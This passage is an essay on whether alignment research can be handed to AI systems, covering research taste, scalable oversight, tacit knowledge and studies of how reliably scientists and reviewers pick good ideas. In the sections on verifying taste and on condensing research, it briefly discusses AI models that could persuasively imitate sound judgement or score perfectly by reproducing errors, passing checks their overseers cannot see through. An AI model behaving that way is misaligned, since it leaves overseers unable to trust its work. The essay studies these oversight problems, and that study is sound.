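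In Wentworth's example, a user asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague with interpretability tools finds that the model is only predicting what text usually follows such a question, and isn't trying to deceive anyone. Their manager is relieved and trusts the answer, although it has nothing to do with how the plan would turn out. The example fits the models of 2023 better than today's, and Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler. But the main point still applies, which is that trying again won't help if nobody notices the mistake.

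Taken literally, the argument is too strong, because people often successfully delegate work they couldn't do themselves. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can still choose a competent surgeon. A review published with Wentworth's essay also points out that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. Otherwise, someone who had solved alignment would struggle to convince anyone else, and people with good ideas would rarely win arguments.

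However, patients judge surgeons by their qualifications and track records, which are useful evidence because other people could see which operations succeeded. Nobody has a track record of aligning systems much more capable than people. Even experts can find strategic arguments about such systems hard to judge. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025) illustrates this with a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano over how abruptly AI would take off. In 2021, people were confused about which of them was right, and an AI could produce arguments that were just as reasonable and just as hard to settle.

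Wentworth recommends that people learn more about alignment before they delegate it. Better interfaces might prevent some mistakes, but their designers would have to know which mistakes to expect. Wentworth thinks even partial understanding makes people better at delegating, so his argument is a reason to keep training human alignment researchers even if machines soon do most of the work.

### Can models learn from tasks that people can check?

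Models might learn to make hard judgements by practising on easier ones. Carlsmith suggests that if a model trains on the easiest physics problems and also does well at the next level, this is evidence that it will do well at a third level that people can't mark. The idea is plausible because leading models have already learned many things that nobody taught them directly.

Bowkis and colleagues explain why it may not be enough. Suppose a developer wants an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The developer could instead train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because the correct predictions are easy to obtain. The agent might learn a lot about why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, it may become excellent at predicting their results without getting any better at designing good tests.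 The developer couldn't easily detect this without already being able to judge the experiments.

They also reject a common argument that models' skill at fuzzy tasks such as writing shows that their judgement will generalise. People can reliably tell good writing from bad, so models could learn to write well from human feedback. This criticism of the example is fair, but it doesn't rule out generalisation in other cases. In the weak-to-strong experiments, strong models were often more accurate than the flawed labels they learned from, although the researchers had correct answers to check them against.

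The success of this approach depends on how the real task differs from the practice task. Hard physics differs from easy physics mainly in difficulty, but deciding whether a research programme has overlooked something is a different kind of question from predicting an experiment's result. A good test would use completed research too recent to be in a model's training data, and check whether training on easy questions improves the model's answers to hard ones whose answers are now known. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments of this sort. Success would make generalisation considerably more credible, though only questions that researchers have settled could be tested this way, and the approach is also meant for questions they can't settle.

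### Can people check the work in smaller pieces?

The other main proposal is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until they narrow their disagreement to one point that a person can check. Other methods divide a task into smaller tasks and combine the answers.

Dividing up a safety assessment doesn't remove the need for taste. One of the smaller questions might be how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the model that a company wants to release, and experts may disagree about that too. Bowkis and colleagues accept that division still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open whether this is true of alignment research. Carlsmith similarly doubts that a large team of untrained people could evaluate new work in string theory,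 even if they divided it into small tasks and listened to AI debates. He is more hopeful about alignment MVPs because they only need to match top human experts, so their work needn't be far beyond the people checking it.

Combining the answers is the harder problem. Most existing methods assume that the parts combine simply, as the steps of a proof do. In a safety assessment, each part is a probability, and the parts may all depend on the same assumption. People could check all ten papers in the earlier example correctly and still underestimate the risk a hundredfold by treating the papers as independent.

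Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which people could examine closely. The agent's score would be how well a second agent can predict the original research's conclusions from the new studies alone. Reviewers would have much less to read and fewer results to combine. But this wouldn't remove an error shared by the whole body of research, because the first agent could earn a perfect score by reproducing that error.

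### Human researchers make mistakes too

Human alignment researchers also rely on proxies, share assumptions and try to impress reviewers, so one can't reject delegation just because machines would sometimes be wrong. Machines should be compared with the people who would otherwise do the work. Bowkis and colleagues accept this and argue only that machine errors are likely to be harder to find than human ones. Their reasons are plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how much harder, and machines might also make fewer errors overall.

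Carlsmith also argues for delegation on the grounds that, if capabilities research is accelerating, alignment research done only by people may come too late, though it may be more reliable. He adds that even research that falls short of an MVP could provide evidence of danger and so help justify slowing down. This use is relatively safe, because a single clear demonstration that a model is dangerous may be easy to check, while evidence that it is safe has to cover every way it might not be. The argument about time is weaker for companies that can wait.

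Carlsmith is also somewhat reassured that companies need better ways to evaluate AI work in every field, since they can't automate biology or business strategy without them. Commercial pressure should therefore produce methods that help alignment too. But these methods may arrive after most of the rapid progress in capabilities. Commercial errors are also usually less serious than alignment errors, since a company can, for example, restart a training run ruined by an undetected mistake.

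### Taste that can't be automated, or can't be verified

None of these arguments shows that machines can't acquire good taste in alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval won't reliably produce it, but a model might still acquire it another way, perhaps by generalising from other sciences. Their stronger conclusion is that people might be unable to tell whether a model has it. A model with excellent strategic judgement and one that persuasively imitates it could propose equally convincing research programmes, and people would have no safe way to tell them apart.

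A direct test of automated taste compares the results of machines' choices with those of skilled researchers' choices. This works for tactical taste when the aim is to raise a trustworthy score. But to test a choice between two alignment programmes meant for much more capable systems, it would need a judge who already knew which programme's results would hold.

The two conclusions call for different research. If machines couldn't acquire this kind of taste, companies would have little reason to train them for it and should concentrate on helping people choose well. If machines can acquire it but nobody can verify that they have, verification would be the most useful work. Bowkis and colleagues propose, among other experiments, giving agents the notes, code and meeting records of a completed research project up to some point, and comparing how well agents and people continue it.

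Nobody should yet rely on a machine's strategic judgement alone to decide whether a powerful model is safe. Human judgement calls for the same caution, since nobody has verified that leading alignment researchers choose the right directions. Researchers can at least compare their reasons and look for disagreements, and they could include machines in that process long before trusting one to decide.

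## Whether choosing an idea can be separated from carrying it out

Plans to divide research between people and machines usually assume that choosing an idea and carrying it out are separate jobs. On this assumption, someone who will not carry out an idea can judge its promise before the work starts about as well as anyone can during it. This separability claim concerns the early part of a project, when most of the budget is unspent, because everyone judges better once the final results are in. The claim would be true if early results were no more informative than the proposal, even if both were nearly useless and nobody could judge well.

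The claim combines a comparison between times with a comparison between people.

| Who judges | Before the work | Early in the work |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who won't do it | A funding panel reads a proposal | An adviser looks at the first results |
| The person doing it | A researcher decides whether to start | A researcher decides whether to go on |

People can keep choosing which ideas to pursue if good choices depend only on seeing results as they arrive. If good choices also depend on experience doing the work, the view that people will keep choosing is harder to defend, because machines would gain that experience while people lost it.

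### Knowledge that proposals leave out

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi held that people know more than they can tell, and called what they can't tell tacit knowledge. Steven Shapin's essay *An Example of the Good Life*, in the London Review of Books, gives the example of cycling. People who can ride a bicycle can't write instructions that would let a non-cyclist get on and ride off, and scientists have the same difficulty describing how to do science. If so, a written proposal leaves out some of what determines whether an idea will work, and a reader who has never done similar work can't supply what is missing.

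*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) provides the best-known evidence. The sociologist Harry Collins followed seven British laboratories that had built or were building a new kind of gas laser. Nobody he spoke to had got one working from written sources alone, although there was a considerable literature. The laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls and staff who moved between them. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory got its laser working with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

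This is mainly evidence about execution. Most of the British scientists first heard that the laser worked from a short note in *New Scientist*, and they needed little tacit knowledge to see that it was worth having. Two other details bear more directly on choosing. The Canadian team built its first laser despite written and verbal assurances that the principle could not work. An improved version then came from a change to the electrodes that the team had made for a mistaken reason. A panel reading proposals would probably have turned down the first laser, and nobody could have proposed the second in advance. But Collins studied a laser that worked, and sceptical outsiders were presumably right about many others that didn't.

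People also seem to acquire taste largely by running experiments and being surprised. That taste is specific to a field, and it soon goes out of date if the field moves fast. Collins told Physics Today (2021) that science is more like learning a language or culture than following formulae, and people learn a language mostly by using it. If so, a professor who last trained a model in 2020 should be a poor judge of what to try next.

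But it isn't clear whether the professor would need to run new experiments or only read about them. Language models allow a cleaner test of this than people do, because a researcher can control exactly what a model has read. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records of real experiments, such as changes to how a small model is trained, and asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the results of other experiments. Across five settings, the average correlation between its ranking of the experiments and the true ranking was 0.51 without the records and 0.77 with records from the same setting. In a separate comparison of five pretraining settings, records from only the other settings raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73.

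Claude had carried out none of these experiments. Information about results improved its judgement, and one researcher could pass that information to another in writing. Timing therefore seems to matter more than who does the work, at least when the records give an exact change and a measured gain, as these do. Laboratories rarely record details like the banister rail.

Results from other settings can also mislead. One proposed change involved Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a model's weights during training. A simple statistical method predicted an improvement because similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere. But the system already used Muon, and the change made it worse. Claude had predicted this even without any records.

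Models that learn from examples don't need anyone to state the rules behind a skill, and some of the forecasting models described earlier did best when they learned from outcomes without any explanation. Polanyi's argument is sometimes taken as a reason why machines can't acquire such skills, but it was a stronger objection when programmers had to write the rules. Knowledge that isn't reflected in the data is harder for models to learn.

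### Choosers who don't do the work

In science, the people who choose ideas are often not the people who carry them out. An adviser may steer ten projects without running an experiment, a funding panel picks from proposals its members will never carry out, and journal editors influence which questions a field takes seriously. Research institutions everywhere rely on these arrangements, which should perform badly if choosing well required doing the work.

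Advisers often choose ideas for their students to carry out, but they have usually spent years doing experiments themselves, and they see their students' results every week or so. Editors mostly judge finished work. Funding panels come closest to judging ideas separately from their execution, but even they consider who will do the work. These arrangements show that the two can be separated, but not that this can be done without making the research worse, since a lab head with ten projects has little choice but to separate them.

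Separating the two also requires that an idea's success not depend too much on who carries it out, since otherwise the idea would hardly have any promise of its own to judge. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues had two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, each implement the same 66 ideas for improving or worsening machine learning systems. The two models' results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other for 58 of the ideas, including 25 for which they were identical. The exceptions included vague ideas, such as using additional data without specifying which, and runs in which one model stopped training too early.

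With older models, the choice of executor could make a large difference. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas for one task produced a valid result when Sonnet implemented them, but only 42% did when GPT-5 implemented the same ideas. The two studies measured different things on different tasks, but together they may suggest that the outcome depends more on the idea when executors are better. If so, choosing an idea is becoming easier to separate from carrying it out as coding agents improve, at least when the idea is precise. When the idea is vague, whoever writes the code still makes part of the choice. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) examines cases where several programs all run and fit the written idea but use different methods.

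Bansal and colleagues also asked five models to predict results before any training. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of ideas. Half of the ideas came from prompts that asked for a worse score, and a model can often recognise such an idea, which makes the result less impressive. The three strongest models also predicted less well when they saw only the idea and not the code, so some of their accuracy depended on somebody having already turned the idea into code.

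### Ideas that looked better on paper

The most direct human evidence comes from two linked studies at Stanford. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 language-processing researchers each wrote one idea on topics such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas per topic and picked the best with an automatic ranker. In another version, one of the study's authors picked the model's best ideas by hand. Another model rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing their source.

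The reviewers rated the agent's ideas as more novel than the human ones (5.6 against 4.8 out of 10) and about equally good overall. The human writers hadn't submitted their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 had come up with theirs on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their submitted ideas only in about the top 43% of their past ideas.

In the second study, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*) recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, 19 from people and 24 from the model. Each researcher wrote a short paper, and they spent an average of 103 hours each. They could change details such as datasets, but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 reviewers then rated the finished projects, again without knowing whether the ideas came from a person or the model.

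| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with so few projects, that difference could easily be due to chance. We can safely conclude that the model's initial lead disappeared, but not that people had better ideas.

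The participants' changes to the ideas explain little of this. Participants made an average of about three changes per project in both groups, all to experimental details. In six of the model's projects, they replaced a proposed evaluation by human raters with an automatic one, which made the results less convincing, but excluding those projects did not change the conclusion.

Reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. Before the ideas were tested, many reviewers assumed that the method would succeed and said they would be excited if it did. Afterwards they could see that it hadn't beaten a simple alternative. They also complained about missing comparisons and heavy use of computing power, which a careful reader might have spotted in the proposal. So part of the error came from what reviewers paid attention to, and better instructions might reduce it. Another likely cause is that the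 agent kept the ideas a ranker judged best from text alone, and ideas selected for looking good on paper tend to do worse than expected when tested.

The initial scores were also poor at predicting which individual ideas would do well. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after the work was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for the model's. With 19 and 24 ideas, the true figures could be as high as about 0.6 and 0.3, but a simple check on the first study suggests that the initial scores contained little information to begin with. Individual reviewers' overall scores for human ideas had a standard deviation of 1.90, and each idea received about 2.4 reviews. If all the ideas had been equally good, their average scores would still have varied by chance, with a standard deviation of

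1.90 / √2.4 ≈ 1.2

The actual figure was 1.16, so the reviewers' overall scores give no evidence that the reviewers could tell the better human ideas from the worse ones. For the ideas the agent ranked highest, the actual figure was 1.34, compared with 1.14 expected from chance, so the reviewers may have detected some real differences there.

This is strong evidence against trusting a few reviewers' scores for ideas that haven't been carried out. It is weaker evidence that choosing an idea can't be separated from carrying it out, because all the reviewers were outsiders. Nobody asked the 43 people doing the work to predict its outcome after, say, ten hours, or showed outsiders the same early results. Comparing the two groups' predictions would show whether doing the work helps people predict its outcome better than seeing the early results alone. The rule against changing the method also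 made the separation stricter than usual, since a researcher who finds a flaw in an idea will normally try to fix it.

The reviewers may have missed some useful information in the proposals. Wen and colleagues tested their fine-tuned forecaster on unpublished ideas from this study, and its modest success on them hints that the text contained some clues about which ideas would work. Newer models' proposals still have a similar weakness, since reviewers for *IdeaTaste* scored them 20 points below published papers on expected success but only 4 points below on presentation.

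Si and several colleagues later built a system that implements ideas automatically and returns the results to the model that proposed them. In one test, GPT-5 wrote ideas for training a small language model more efficiently. The team compared up to 240 ideas written without feedback with three rounds of 80 in which GPT-5 could read earlier results. Both approaches did about equally well in the first round, but the one with feedback was clearly ahead from the second round on. Since the model and the number of trials were the same, this is good evidence that choosing ideas during the work works better than choosing them all beforehand.

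However, feedback did not always improve taste. When Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B using the experimental results as a reward, its average idea improved but its best idea did not. The model had converged on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement.

### Choosing as results come in

In Anthropic's April 2026 study of automated alignment researchers, agents far outscored two people on one problem. The study's development phase provides some related evidence. Wen and colleagues first gave the agents a sensible-looking workflow: propose an idea, plan it, write the code, run a quick check, train in full, analyse the results and repeat. The agents did better with no workflow. When an idea depended on an untested hypothesis, following the fixed steps led them to run a full experiment too early, while agents without the steps first tested the hypothesis using few resources.

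Suppose a full experiment costs $100, the hypothesis behind it has a 30% chance of being true, and a reliable test costs $5. Testing first, and running the full experiment only if the hypothesis holds, reduces the average cost to $5 + 0.3 × $100 = $35. An agent has to be free to change its plan after the test to get this saving, and whoever drew up the plan beforehand can't make that decision for it.

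The same reasoning helps explain why the agents did worse with specific ideas prepared in advance than with vague directions. But those ideas were also less varied, so commitment to them may not explain the whole difference. Wen and colleagues also did not repeat these comparisons at full scale. In the August follow-up, agents could abandon the human ideas they started with, and those ideas did not clearly hurt their results.

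All this concerns agents working alone. When people work with agents, the person and the agent do divide the decisions, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). The study covered about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding tool between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Claude made about 80% of execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

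The figures measure who made the decisions, not who would have made them better. They exclude sessions in which agents ran without a person, where Claude presumably made more of the choices. Most of the included sessions involved ordinary software work, in which the user often knows quite well what the result should be.

The results on expertise are more useful for the separability claim. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice in the subject reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. A programming background made little difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a program must enforce can apparently direct the work without being able to write the program.

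This supports dividing the jobs between people and machines when the person can see results and correct course, as users could in a typical session of about four exchanges. One weakness in the evidence is that Claude rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. Even if the finding is sound, users could draw on accounting knowledge they had acquired elsewhere. In research, the relevant knowledge often comes from the experiments themselves, and a person who delegates all of them has to learn it by reading the results.

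### Problems posed by people and solved by machines

The mathematical results of late 2026 concern problems that people had chosen long before machines solved them. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that no algorithm can solve a certain logic problem, 3-SAT, in less than exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the central algorithm with no human input. In December, Google DeepMind announced a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the team of agents that did that work, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

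These results, especially the 3-SAT algorithm, are strong evidence that machines can make excellent tactical choices. The machines did more than hunt for counterexamples, which they might find by trying enough cases. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis posted on LessWrong by djbinder, found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed open problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. But we can't tell from a successful proof how many failed attempts came before it. Mathematics is unusually well suited to search because a computer can check a finished proof, so some of what looks like taste may have come from making many attempts.

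The proofs don't show that a machine can choose an approach for someone else to carry out, because the same system typically had the idea, worked through the details and changed course when something failed. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the 3-SAT result. People improved the approach once they could see that it worked, which fits the other evidence that choosing is easier after seeing results.

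Mathematicians posed the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture decades before anyone could prove this case of it, and others agreed that it was worth proving. This may be the clearest example of people choosing a problem separately from solving it, and it seems to have worked well. However, a famous problem owes its reputation partly to later work on it. Computer scientists came to care about the Exponential Time Hypothesis because they kept finding results that depended on it. The machines therefore started from a list of problems that many researchers had tested over years, and their success on that list is no evidence that they had the strategic taste to draw it up.

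Alignment has no comparable list, because researchers have yet to turn many of its vague concerns into precise questions.

### What a good choice is when trying is cheap

An idea with probability p of success, value v if it succeeds and cost c to try is worth trying when

p × v > c, or p > c/v

If success is worth $1 million and a trial costs $200,000, an idea is worth trying only if it has at least a 20% chance of success. If agents reduce the cost to $2,000, a 0.2% chance is enough. Ideas with a 5% and a 15% chance would then both be worth trying, and telling them apart would only help in deciding which to try first. A good chooser would give more weight to the value of success, and would accept many ideas that a sensible researcher used to reject.

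The chooser would also have to care more about false successes. Suppose every idea that works passes its experiment, but so do 1% of those that don't. Among 1,000 ideas with a 20% chance each of working, about 200 good ones and 8 bad ones would pass. If each had a 0.2% chance, about 2 good ones and 10 bad ones would pass, so most of the apparent discoveries would be wrong. When trials take little time or money, a good idea is therefore partly one that is unlikely to seem to work when it doesn't. Researchers already find this difficult to judge on paper. *InsightPro* (November 2026) compared experts' ratings of ideas that had not been carried out and found that the experts agreed least about whether an idea was sound.

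The separability claim matters less for tactical choices when trials take little time and compute. Someone who can't decide between ten experiments can start all ten and drop eight the next morning, so they have less need to judge them in advance. Strategic choices benefit much less, because such trials on today's models can't settle which directions will matter for far more capable ones. As computing gets cheaper, the time an expert needs to understand each result also soon becomes the main part of c, because that time doesn't fall.

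## How reliably human scientists pick good ideas

The better experienced scientists are at predicting which ideas will succeed, the harder it is to automate their taste. If they mostly guess, a mediocre machine may already be good enough.

### Hits and total output

The psychologist Dean Simonton, who studied the careers of scientists and other creators, concluded that quality largely follows quantity. His equal-odds rule holds that a scientist's hits rise in proportion to total output. Forthmann and Dumas (2022), in *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, write it as

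H = ρT + u

where H is the number of hits, T is the total number of works, ρ is the average hit rate, and u is the individual's departure from the average. If ρ is 0.1, a scientist with 20 papers can expect 2 hits and one with 100 papers can expect 10. The rule also implies that prolific scientists have neither a better nor a worse hit rate than others.

If the number of successful ideas depends on how many ideas scientists try, taste matters less, and a laboratory should try more ideas, as advocates of search propose. Simonton (2021) argues in *Scientific Creativity* that this happens because scientists largely don't know beforehand how useful a creative idea will be, so they have to generate ideas and test them. But he defines an idea's creativity as the product of its originality, its usefulness and how little its creator knew about that usefulness in advance. This makes the conclusion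 partly true by definition, since an idea counts as less creative if its creator correctly judged beforehand that it was promising.

The data are also consistent with differences in individual skill. Forthmann and Dumas reanalysed the records of 50 eminent American neurosurgeons, whose number of first-author papers correlated at 0.61 with their total citations and at 0.86 with the number of those papers that had been cited at least once. The second correlation is high partly because the cited papers are a subset of all the papers. Six of the surgeons earned clearly more citations per paper than nearly all the rest. Another surgeon, Elsberg, was near the bottom on this measure, although an earlier ranking had put him among the ten most creative. The rule allows for such differences through u.

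A more basic problem is that publication records contain only the ideas scientists kept. Someone who drops nine ideas for each one they publish may have excellent taste, but neither H nor T reflects the dropped ideas.

### A lasting factor multiplied by luck

In 2016, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, proposed a model that separates a scientist's lasting contribution from luck:

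c₁₀ = Q × p

In this model, the number of citations a paper receives in its first ten years, c₁₀, is the project's potential p multiplied by the scientist's personal factor Q. All scientists draw p at random from the same distribution, and each scientist's Q stays constant throughout their career. A project with a potential of 5 would bring 10 citations to a scientist with a Q of 2, and 30 to one with a Q of 6.

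Sinatra and colleagues fitted the model to 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. The variance of log p was 0.93 and that of log Q was 0.21, so luck accounted for about 82% of the variation in log citations. One standard deviation of luck multiplies a project's citations by about 2.6, while one standard deviation of Q multiplies them by about 1.6. The AI Futures Project assumes a similar factor, 1.5, for one standard deviation of research taste, though Q also includes anything else that consistently raises a scientist's citations.

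Q still makes a large difference over a career. A physicist with a Q of 1.2 must write at least 100 papers to expect the best of them to reach 30 citations, while one with a Q of 10 can expect 250 for the best paper from the same number. In this model, writing more papers also helps the second physicist more, since doubling their output would add more than 50 citations to their best paper, compared with about 7 for the first.

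Sinatra and colleagues treat the choice of project as luck, which, taken literally, implies that no physicist picks better projects than any other. Citation records can't establish this. A physicist who always picked projects with twice the usual potential would have the same citation record as one who got twice as much out of ordinary projects, so the model would give both the same Q. Lasting strategic taste would therefore be counted as part of Q.

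Q does not seem to grow with experience. A physicist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between, which Sinatra and colleagues call the random-impact rule. They also compared the first and second halves of 823 long careers, and for 95% of them any change in Q was no larger than chance would produce. If researchers' taste kept improving for decades, their best papers should be among their later ones. Perhaps they acquire most of their taste before they have published much, or perhaps what they learn later only makes up for what goes out of date.

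Later studies found the same general pattern, with some exceptions. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra's *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found it in film, music, books and 14 scientific fields, but luck accounted for only 52% to 56% of the variation in the sciences. The earlier figure may be higher because physicists whose careers last 20 years differ less from one another than scientists in general do. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) confirmed the random-impact rule in every sample except faculty members followed around the time of tenure, when incentives change. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers* (2023) measured innovation by how far a paper eclipses the work it builds on, and found that the timing of a scientist's most innovative paper is not entirely random. In the model in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*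 (2017), the personal factor rises for a limited period instead of staying constant.

### Skill, resources or reputation

A stable Q is evidence for something like taste, but it could also reflect a good laboratory or a famous name. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematics would be the same if Q reflected a scientist's education or institution.

Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, showed that reputation alone could produce a similar pattern. He simulated 1,000 equally talented scientists with 25 papers each. They mostly copied citations from earlier papers, favoring authors who already had many citations. In over half of the simulations, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. If citations had been assigned at random, the chance of this would have been about 0.2%.

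The simulation shows that talent isn't needed to explain repeated success, but it doesn't show that talent plays no part. Simkin also reports that only 6 of 22 winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, were on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists. Still, that is 27% of the winners, compared with 0.93% of all mathematicians. Among physicists, Q identified Nobel laureates better than total citations or the number of papers did.

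Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, tried to separate a permanent personal factor from momentum, in which one success temporarily helps the next. They studied about 14,000 programmers and measured the impact of their work by how many other software packages came to depend on it. Momentum should fade as two works by the same person get further apart, but a permanent factor should not. They therefore fitted

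r(k) = A + B × dᵏ

where r(k) is the correlation between the impacts of works k places apart, A is the permanent part, B is the strength of momentum, and d, which is below 1, is how much of it survives each step. A was about 0.25, which made up only 19% of the total, A + B. This share is uncertain, because it rose to 35% or even 100% when Ibrahim and Zaki handled a gap in the records differently. They don't call the permanent part skill, since it also includes visibility and position on the platform.

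Taste can therefore explain only part of Q, and Q explains a minority of the differences in citations. But this limit applies only to differences between professionals. If all long-serving physicists share a great deal of taste, that shared taste won't show up in Q, and a machine without it could do far worse than any of them.

### Two committees and the same papers

Selection experiments test judgement more directly. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two independent committees review the same sample of submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger repeat in 2021, in which neither committee knew that another was reviewing the same paper.

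| | 2014 | 2021 | Expected by chance in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 | |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% | 77.3% |

In 2021, both committees accepted 99 papers, and they disagreed about another 203. The committees clearly did better than chance, but running the review again would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. Some of the disagreement was over borderline cases. When Beygelzimer and colleagues allowed for decisions that the responsible reviewer had marked as open to change, disagreement fell to 16%.

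The two committees agreed much less about which papers were best. One chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Random choices would have shared about one. Any noisy score is worse at identifying the few best candidates than at removing the weaker half, but a laboratory that can pursue only a few ideas needs to identify the best ones.

People who knew the work well also disagreed. When co-authors ranked the papers they had written together, they disagreed about which of two papers was better around a third of the time. They would have disagreed half the time if they had ranked the papers at random. So lack of time or knowledge can't be the only reason reviewers disagree.

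Disagreement among reviewers would matter less if their average score predicted a paper's success. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) followed up the 2014 papers and found that reviewers' quality scores correlated with later citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Still, these reviewers were judging finished results, which is easier than choosing among untested ideas.

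### Judging proposals

Grant reviewers do have to judge ideas in advance. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed reviews from four Norwegian funders, starting from a set of 134,991. They estimated reliability, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications and not from the reviewers or chance. For a single review, it was between 0.18 and 0.29. The average of k reviews has a reliability of

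kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the reliability of one review. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, the funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application. They used between three and five on average.

If reviewers err independently, a score's correlation with a proposal's true quality cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. The ceiling for a single review is therefore between 0.42 and 0.54. At best, one reviewer is about as good as the forecaster with a correlation of 0.5 in the earlier search calculation. That forecaster's favourite out of 100 ideas was no better than the best of six ideas tried at random.

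Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although the researchers had expected specialists to agree more. Specialists may notice more problems that informed people disagree about, or they may receive the most complex applications. Removing every reviewer's general tendency to score high or low would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%, so differences in strictness were not the main cause.

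Some studies report better agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* found very high agreement among reviewers for a European grant scheme. But reviewers who give nearly everything a similar score can agree closely without telling good proposals from bad. Among the Norwegian funders, the one whose reviewers disagreed least also had the lowest reliability. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Chance explains part of that gap, because two reviewers who each reject most applications will often reject the same one.

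Peer-review scores seem to predict later output, but weakly. Hesselberg and colleagues quote a literature review that called peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". Danielle Li and Leila Agha found one of the more favourable results in *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), which examined more than 130,000 grants funded by the US National Institutes of Health. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after they accounted for the applicants' track records and institutions. So reviewers had noticed something about the proposals beyond the applicant's reputation. The effect is small compared with the role of luck in the Sinatra model, though it would probably be larger if the rejected proposals had also received funding.

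### What successful scientists report

Many successful scientists nevertheless believe that choosing the right problem was decisive. The mathematician Richard Hamming argued in his 1986 talk *You and Your Research* that scientists who don't work on important problems are unlikely to do important work. He recalled asking chemists at Bell Labs what the important problems in their field were, and then why they weren't working on them. He considered a problem important only if someone had a reasonable way to attack it, which ruled out problems such as time travel.

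The biologist Uri Alon gave similar advice in *How to Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (2009). He suggested comparing problems by their feasibility and how much knowledge they would add, and recommended that new students start with easier ones. He also advised researchers to think for about three months before committing to a problem.

Such testimony is a good source of hypotheses about how scientists choose problems, but it can't show how reliably they choose well, because we rarely hear from people who chose the same way and failed. Suppose 1,000 scientists pursue important problems and 20 succeed, while another 1,000 pursue safe problems and one has a major success. Nearly all the famous scientists would recommend important problems, and they would be right that this improves the odds. But 980 people who followed the same advice would have failed, and we couldn't tell from interviewing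 the other 20 whether they had better judgement or better luck.

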